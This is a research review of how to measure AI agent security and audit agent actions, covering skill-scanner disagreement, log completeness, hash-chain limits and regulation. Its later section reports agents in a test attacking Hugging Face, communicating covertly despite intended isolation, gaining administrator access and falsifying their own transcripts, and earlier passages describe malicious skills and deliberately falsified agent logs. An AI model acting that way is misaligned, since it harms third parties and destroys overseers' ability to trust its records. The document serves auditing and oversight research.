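Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases. Perhaps three of the 30 random applications that Majeed and colleagues checked kept no log, so their check provides very little evidence of how well the classifier recognises a missing log. A classifier that labelled every application as keeping a log would have been right about 91% of the time. The researchers also fixed mistakes and settled uncertain cases by hand, so the formula fits their final figures only roughly.

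*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the same formula with measured error rates. Its detector reported vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills. In a check of 200 skills, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones (82.5%) and cleared 129 of the 137 others (94.2%). The misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the corrected rate is 26.5%. The overall rate is therefore trustworthy, but individual verdicts are not, since about 16% of the flagged skills would be false alarms. Kraishan's method, which removes only false alarms, would have lowered the same rate to about 22%.

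### Scanner disagreement on ClawHub

Three teams reported in 2026 how often several scanners flagged skills on ClawHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses skills collected in about March. Koc and colleagues took their snapshot on 31 May. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses audit reports on about 85,000 skills.

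| Scanner | Comparison | Skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Holzbauer and colleagues | 16.7% |
| VirusTotal | Holzbauer and colleagues | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw's scanner | Holzbauer and colleagues | 41.9% |
| Static analysis | Koc and colleagues | 6.6% |
| VirusTotal | Koc and colleagues | 7.8% |
| SkillSpector | Koc and colleagues | 48.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (findings rated high or above) | Yang and colleagues | 28.0% |
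| SkillSpector (findings rated high or above) | Yang and colleagues | 50.4% |

The rates differ partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, so it mainly detects known malware. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to check whether a skill's instructions take on too much authority. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review classed as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the skills classed as only suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%.

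VirusTotal's rate fell from 36.2% in the first comparison to 7.8% in the second, so the March figure would have been badly wrong by June, even for the same registry and scanner. Different targets don't explain the drop, and neither paper offers an explanation. The registry roughly quadrupled in size between the two comparisons, and ClawHub may have changed how it recorded the results.

In the data from Koc and colleagues, any two of the three scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Pairwise Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was at most 0.082. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of skills, and all three flagged 0.69%. A researcher could report either percentage as the share of flagged skills, depending on whether they require a flag from one scanner or from all three.

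Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found a similar pattern in June, using static analysis, VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model. The three methods disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. They agreed on the other 62%, but almost all of that agreement was on the 37,842 skills that none of them flagged, and only 446 skills were flagged by all three.

Xiong and Zhang also had two annotators judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The annotators flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader criterion than malice.

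| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 84.5% | 50.7% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 95.4% | 74.8% |

The annotators' judgements imply that 24.2% of the skills no scanner flagged also deserved review. Counting every skill with at least one flag would therefore miss some that deserved review, and it would also include many false alarms.

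These error rates come from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, and they may not hold for the whole registry. Even if they did, they couldn't reliably correct the static scanner's figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, and here it is only 0.17. The correction raises the scanner's 6.6% to about 11%, but varying the specificity across its 95% interval gives corrected rates from below zero, which is impossible, to 25%.

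The share of skills a scanner flags also depends on its threshold. Yang and colleagues report that SkillSpector had at least one finding, however minor, for 91.4% of skills and recommended against installing 45.8%. The language model inside a scanner can matter just as much. They tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best, skill-vetter, wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign skills when it ran on Qwen3.6 and 30.8% on GPT-5.4, while catching 93% to 95% of the malicious ones.

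If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, skill-vetter would, at those error rates, flag about 7% of the registry using Qwen3.6 and about 31% using GPT-5.4. Even with Qwen3.6, roughly seven of every eight flags would be false. A detector can do well on a test set that is 60% malicious and still greatly overstate how common a rare problem is.

By contrast, ClawHub's static moderation engine caught only 66 of the 886 malicious skills in the same test at its "malicious" threshold, but it flagged no benign ones. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested one set of skills with four language models. The share classified as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on the model.

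Holzbauer and colleagues show that changing the unit of counting can more than double a rate, even with the same scanners. On the marketplace Skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of skills. Counting a repository as flagged if any of its skills was flagged raised the rate to 45.9%, because a repository with many skills has more chances to be flagged. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the rate was 61.4%.

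When a language model compared 2,887 flagged cases with the rest of the repository each skill came from, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That is a share of the flagged cases, not an estimate of how many skills overall are malicious. Two reviewers agreed that 18 repositories from the flagged set were benign, which supports the view that most alarms were false. But the model received at most three other files from each repository, and an attacker could write a repository that makes a harmful skill look normal.

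The disagreement among skill scanners shows that one detector's rate establishes little on its own. It doesn't show that the host figures are wrong, because skill scanners measure danger, not whether logs or approval gates are present. Majeed and colleagues used one model for the full set of hosts, so a second, independently built classifier would be a useful check.

### Abandoned, unreachable and closed projects

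Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined an early form of the sampling problem in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. Over 14 days they collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces, then removed placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and repositories without working code. Less than half remained as valid projects, though the paper gives their number as 8,401 in one place and 8,656 in another. On MCP Market, only 26.4% of server entries were valid.

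If 5,000 of the 8,401 valid projects kept logs, the logging rate would be 60% among valid projects but only 28% among all entries. Because 41.9% of projects appear in more than one marketplace, adding up the marketplaces' listings would also count many projects more than once.

The filter may still have let through repositories that were not working MCP servers. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. They collected their data in 2025, when MCP was at most about a year old, so almost none of those repositories could have contained a working MCP server when their developers last changed them. Majeed and colleagues set their activity cutoff at January 2024, before the protocol existed, so it would remove almost no abandoned MCP hosts, though their ten-star minimum would remove some.

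Unreachable projects create a different uncertainty. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers and found at least one flaw in 2,183 of them, or 15.2%. Kraishan leaves the other servers out of the calculation and reports why each group is missing. The rate for the whole registry would be 10.1% if none of the missing servers had a flaw and 43.8% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how far the registry's rate could be from 15.2% if the missing third differs from the rest.

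Dropping dead entries can also remove some of the worst cases of missing provenance. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have registered again. Anyone who then installed one of these skills could have received the attacker's code. Users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times.

Code studies omit closed products. In the study by Yao and colleagues, adding seven of them cut the share of unapproved host–server pairs by about 13 percentage points. The approval rate among open-source hosts is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among products a firm might buy.

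### Counting by use

Most of these studies count each repository, server or skill once. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills had 46.9% of all downloads, while the bottom half had 18.8%. Counting each skill equally therefore gives half the weight to skills with less than a fifth of downloads.

Weighting tools by downloads can change a result considerably. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails, made up 36.0% of the tools but 64.8% of downloads.

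Download figures are only a rough guide to use. Stein could match them to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, so some of the difference may reflect which servers had download data. Downloads also measure installations rather than calls. A firm may install a server once and call it a thousand times a day, while an automated test system may download it every hour and never call it. Remote servers can be used without a download.

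In an invented example, two registries each have 100 servers and 10,000 calls a day, 50 of which send, delete or pay for something.

| | Registry A | Registry B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers that log their calls | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Calls that leave a log | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
| Destructive calls that leave a log | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

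A rate weighted by use can mislead if harmless calls dominate it. Counting servers makes A look twice as good as B at logging. Counting calls makes B look far better, because most of A's traffic goes to a popular weather service that keeps no log. But weather requests matter little to someone investigating a leaked email, and A is better again when only destructive calls are counted.

Researchers who weight a rate by use also have to weight the detector's error rates by use. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that if a labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen items, error rates from an unweighted check will give the wrong correction. This could easily happen with hosts. Popular applications may have larger codebases, and a classifier limited to 20 files would then miss more of their approval gates, so its errors would be concentrated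 in the hosts that count most toward the weighted rate.

### A minimum standard for reporting a rate

These studies suggest that a published rate should come with at least the following:

1. **The sample.** The date, the list that the researchers started from, the unit they counted, and how many candidates they lost at each step. Old data may be impossible to collect again. The public archive of ClawHub skills that Xiong and Zhang used went offline during their study.
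2. **The test.** What counts as a log, gate or flaw, at what threshold, and whether the feature has to be on by default.
3. **The detector.** Its version and settings, including any language model inside it.
4. **The errors.** Sensitivity and specificity for each question, from hand labels by at least two people. The labelled sample should include cases that the detector didn't flag. Both the raw and the corrected rate should appear, with intervals.
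5. **The unknowns.** The number of cases without an answer, and how far they could move the rate. Researchers shouldn't count them as "no".
6. **The weighting.** Whether each project counts once. If usage data exist, the study should also give the rate by use and, where possible, the rate for destructive calls.

Majeed and colleagues already meet much of this standard. They report their search date, their filters and the number of repositories left after each main step. Nine applications had no clear answer on approval gates, but counting them all one way or the other would keep the 37.2% rate between 37.0% and 37.6%. They do not report sensitivity or specificity for approval gates, or the share of tool calls that pass through hosts with a gate.

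Other researchers could supply the error rates, because the dataset is public. If they labelled 200 random applications by hand, about 74 would have a gate, which is enough to measure a sensitivity near 95% to within about five percentage points. Only the companies that run the hosts could supply the share of calls.

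## Whether existing logs can settle a claim about what an agent did

Even if the 90.8% logging rate for open-source hosts were free of error, it would show only that records exist. A log entry may prove that an agent sent a particular email, but it cannot rule out that the agent sent others that were never logged.

Having a log is therefore weak evidence of accountability. A firm can often use its own records to show that its agent broke a rule once, but to show that the agent always followed the rule, it usually needs a matching record from a system outside the agent's control.

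### What a claim has to name

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which Yue Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from the kind of statement that firms make to customers, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check a claim like this only if it names four things in advance:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
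- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The firm's sentence specifies none of them. Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as a claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For the claim to be true, each email must have met version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a grant (a recorded permission) that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

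The new claim is much narrower. It excludes emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A firm could advertise the broad claim and prove only the narrow one, so customers need to see both.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish at least one violation. It is "supported" if they show that every action within its scope was recorded and complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

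This makes a claim hard to support. If the agent sent 400 emails in March and the auditor could match 399 to a valid grant, the claim would be undecidable. Financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave both aside. An auditor who used their method should report the 399 matches as well as the verdict, because a firm with one gap is in a very different position from a firm with no records.

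### Five states of evidence

The March claim depends on the agent's log, an authorization server's record of the grants, and a mail gateway's record of every external delivery. Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the case can't show how often each situation occurs.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable |
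| B | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant first | This email met P-7 |
| C | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
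| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable |

Most published counts of approval gates rest on evidence like State A, since they come from code and default settings.

In State C, the confirmation appears under an employee's account, so a person may well have agreed to send the email. The firm's original sentence might then be true of this email in the everyday sense. The email still fails because P-7 accepts only a grant from the server. If P-7 accepted chat confirmations, the auditor couldn't establish a violation, but couldn't support the claim either, because only the agent's own software recorded the click.

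The contradiction also requires the server's log to be complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant. If grants stay valid for a week, an hour's gap in that week's log could make it impossible to tell whether the email was approved. Long-lived approvals therefore make violations harder to prove, although they reduce how often people are prompted.

In State D, the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, not as a breach of P-7, because the grant may have existed. This protects firms from false accusations. But it also benefits a firm that loses logs that would have shown a breach, so a regulator would need a separate penalty for missing records.

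The agent may have sent the extra email in State E by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could probably tell which of these happened.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot judge a claim "supported" without certain evidence. Their proofs compare two histories that leave identical records. Suppose the claim is that an agent sent only approved emails in March. In the first history, the claim is true. In the second, the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both cases. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "contradicted" would be wrong in the first history and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

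The auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. One source is a log that the agent doesn't write, such as that of a gateway that every email must pass through. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions, because the agent's log may omit emails that the gateway delivered or list emails that were never sent.

**Authorization bound to arguments.** An independent record must show that a person approved the specific details the policy covers. A grant that names only the customer can't show whether the employee agreed to send a particular file. An approval entry without the draft has the same weakness. Even a full grant can't show that the employee understood what the file contained.

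A signature can show that nobody has altered the log entries the auditor received, but not that the agent's software created an entry for every action.

The warning about integrity follows from the coverage condition, but it is still useful because vendors often offer signed logs as complete audit trails.

The proofs assume that the agent's log may be missing actions but contains no false ones, and that independent systems record accurately. Both assumptions can fail. In the March case, the firm's own identity and IT teams export the server and gateway logs. Those exports may satisfy the firm's internal auditor, but the recipient of a leaked document would still have to trust the firm. The gateway also captures all the agent's mail only if the agent has no other way to send it. A skill that contacts an outside mail provider directly would bypass the gateway.

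Tallam is more optimistic about incomplete records and argues that partial evidence can still narrow down what a system did. The two views are compatible. If the gateway's log is accurate, at most four emails left by that route, even if nobody can establish who sent the fourth.

### How a valid log can miss an event

A hash chain links its entries by this rule:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values. Suppose an agent sends emails A, B and C and logs all three. If someone later deletes B's entry, C's fingerprint no longer matches, because the software computed it from B's. But if the software never logs B, it computes C's fingerprint from A's, and the resulting two-entry chain is valid.

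*Hearsay* tested this with aider, a coding agent. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also omit things when no one has interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the calls nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so the gap wouldn't hide a sent email, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the agent had first tried to do.

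Crashes can remove the newest entries from a log. *No Decision Without a Record* examines a service that allows or denies tool calls and keeps a hash-chained record of its decisions. When the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, crashes in five test runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. Every shortened chain still passed verification. A log can also lose entries when several processes write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records disappeared with two processes and 31.32% with eight.

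A log can also contain decisions that nobody acted on, so an entry that allows an email doesn't prove that the email was sent. In the main tests of the decision service, 287 requests received no answer but still appeared in the record, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting.

Sequence numbers help with some of these failures. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders that number every event on each channel, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for channels that pass through a recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly makes completeness a non-goal and protects only the events that reach it.

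*Hearsay* also comes closest to counting independent records. It used a language model to inspect the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log that the framework writes itself, and the other 13 have no such log. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The sample is small, and a firm can add its own gateway. Still, zero out of 16 is a better guide than the 90.8% logging rate to whether agent software keeps records that can prove a claim.

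More careful reading doesn't solve the problem. When researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, the model best at telling altered records from originals detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% of the changes. On a separate set of runs, a program that compared each record with a ledger kept outside the agent's software caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

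That ledger came from a research sandbox, which few firms have. But the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched it exactly, so a provider could supply part of a second record. A firm that buys a no-logging contract for privacy gives up that option.

### What laws and technical drafts ask for

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires such records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, "high-risk" systems must be able, throughout their lifetime, to automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the article lists minimum fields, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, it specifies no fields and doesn't require the log to be written independently of the system.

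According to the Act's text as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the system enable overseers to understand its limitations and to remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on automated output. A logged click is poor evidence that an overseer had that understanding or awareness.

These duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the rule starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. An ordinary email agent may never qualify as high-risk.

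Technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September. Zhao and colleagues could not read either text, so their review does not establish whether the standards specify the fields needed to settle the March claim.

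They did review AIMS, a September draft on the identity and authorization of AI agents from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft states that a confirmation in an agent's own interface isn't authorization by itself, which supports the verdict in State C. It also requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the requested action but not its details, so a conforming log could show that the agent sent an email but not to whom.

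*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes a broader design in which users, agents and outside services would each produce records linked by a shared identifier. This addresses coverage well, because a service would record the request it received rather than the agent's account of it. The design still fails if the service refuses to keep a record or all the parties collude.

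Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record lists the agent, the user, the service and the operation, but has no field for the operation's arguments. Their sample approval shows a user giving an agent permission to write to a calendar, not approving a particular event. The same format for email would show only that someone had allowed the agent to send messages. They describe the fields as placeholders, so a later version could add the recipient and a hash of the attachment.

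| Document | Status | Gap for the March claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | No required fields for email |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | No record of what an approver saw or understood |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | No recipient or attachment among the minimum fields |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual IETF draft | No arguments in the sample records |
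| NIST AI 300-1 | US draft on AI documentation | Covers data and models, with no defined field for approval gates |

Zhao and colleagues want standards to require that each approval be tied to exact arguments and that every class of consequential action have a named second log writer. Both changes would help more than a general duty to log, but would also create more personal data and more work.

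### The privacy objection

The records that settle a claim about emails contain recipients, approvers and times, and sometimes the documents themselves. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that linking records through an identifier shared across services would let others trace a person's activity from one service to the next. Even an entry with no readable content shows that an interaction took place.

They suggest storing hashes in shared logs and keeping the content elsewhere, encrypting some fields for a named auditor, and using a different identifier for each service when nobody needs to link records across services. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events.

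These measures work well for P-7. An auditor can compare the attachment's hash in the grant with the hash at the gateway without opening the file. They work less well for the complaint that the email revealed confidential information, because someone has to read the document to judge that. If the firm has deleted it, the auditor can only use the hash to check whether another copy is identical. Hashing also protects email addresses poorly, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

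According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting the second record to the fields that the verdict requires. That is a sensible default, but a firm can't predict every dispute, and a record designed only for P-7 may not settle a different complaint.

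### The cost objection

The decision service in *No Decision Without a Record* saves each decision before it answers. Under light load, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long. Another prototype cited in the paper handled 27,193 requests a second with buffered records, but only about 242 when it saved each record to disk first.

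These slowdowns are large for a busy platform but unimportant for most single firms. At 58.5 decisions a second, a firm could check about five million tool calls a day. That rate comes from one laptop, and a slower database lowers it sharply.

Lost availability may be the greater drawback. If the service can't save a decision, a strict setting blocks the tool call, so a database failure would stop the firm's agent from sending any email. In 70 runs of the strict setting with deliberately induced faults, the record included every decision that reached a client. A looser setting lets the call run and saves a marker that no decision exists. Under the rules for the March claim, an email with such a marker would probably be undecidable, but the auditor would know about it. The looser setting is the default, so a firm that wants the strict guarantee has to change it.

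Approvals also take staff time. Zhao and colleagues reply that a person can approve a defined batch of emails, and an auditor can still check each email against that batch. This avoids constant prompts, but it depends on the person reading the whole list.

### The Hugging Face investigation as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited in two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work over six days at OpenAI.

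The investigators had two main records: a copy of a message board that the agents had used without permission, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI held both and chose what to supply. The investigators could ask for more, and did receive more, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

This is far more than most firms would have, and it settled important questions. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the records show that about 1,200 of them communicated, which in Zhao and colleagues' terms contradicts a claim that they were isolated. The investigators also concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

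METR tested coverage by comparing the two records. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The comparison is like matching an agent's log against a mail gateway's records, except that here both records came from the organisation under investigation. Hugging Face provided a small outside check, as it reported cutting off access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

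Several matters stayed unresolved:

- **Timing.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and an unknown share ended too early. Some messages had also travelled by other routes.
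- **False entries.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the examples that the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- **Later edits.** The investigators found no successful deletion or editing of either record, but couldn't exclude it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

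The false entries undermine the assumption in Zhao and colleagues' proofs that an agent's log never contains an action that didn't happen. If agents can tamper with their own transcripts, an auditor needs a second record to establish a violation as well as compliance.

Even a complete log can be too long for people to check directly. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, using roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Those agents made mistakes that people missed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The March claim is easier to check because a simple program can compare recipients, hashes and times.

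### A field study of decidable claims

Nobody appears to have measured how often real firms can settle claims like the one about March. Email is a practical place to start because many firms already have a gateway that logs deliveries. Researchers could recruit 30 firms whose agents send external email and ask each to give its agent a separate mail account for one month, which would remove most of the doubt about who sent each message.

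Before the month begins, the researchers would fix the wording of three claims and the rule for judging each one:

| Claim | Records to compare |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's log contains every external email that it sent | Agent log and gateway log |
| A person approved each email's recipient and attachment before it left | Approval record and gateway log |
| Each email went through the version of the tool that the firm had reviewed | Version or hash in the agent log, and the firm's review record |

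The comparison should start from the gateway's list, because a sample from the agent's log could never include an email that the log omitted. It should also cover every email. If 100 sampled emails all had valid approvals, about 3% of all emails could still lack one, or 60 emails at a firm that sent 2,000. A program could run this comparison on the firm's own computers and send the researchers only the verdicts and the names of missing fields. Two people could then check a sample at each firm.

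The researchers should test their method separately on emails with known answers. Zhao and colleagues propose planting violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole entries and re-signing the shortened log. The test would measure correct verdicts, false accusations and how long each check takes. It should also include clean records, and the researchers should set the rules before anyone creates the data, as *Hearsay* did for one of its tests.

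For each claim, the main results would be the share of emails with a clear answer and the share of firms that reached each verdict. Emails from one firm are usually logged in the same format, so the number of firms limits the precision. With 30 firms, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Firms that volunteer would probably keep better records than average, so the results would overstate how often logs can settle a claim.

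The researchers should also note whether each firm's host passes the logging test that Majeed and colleagues used. They could then report how many of the hosts that log something have the records needed to establish whether a person approved a particular email.
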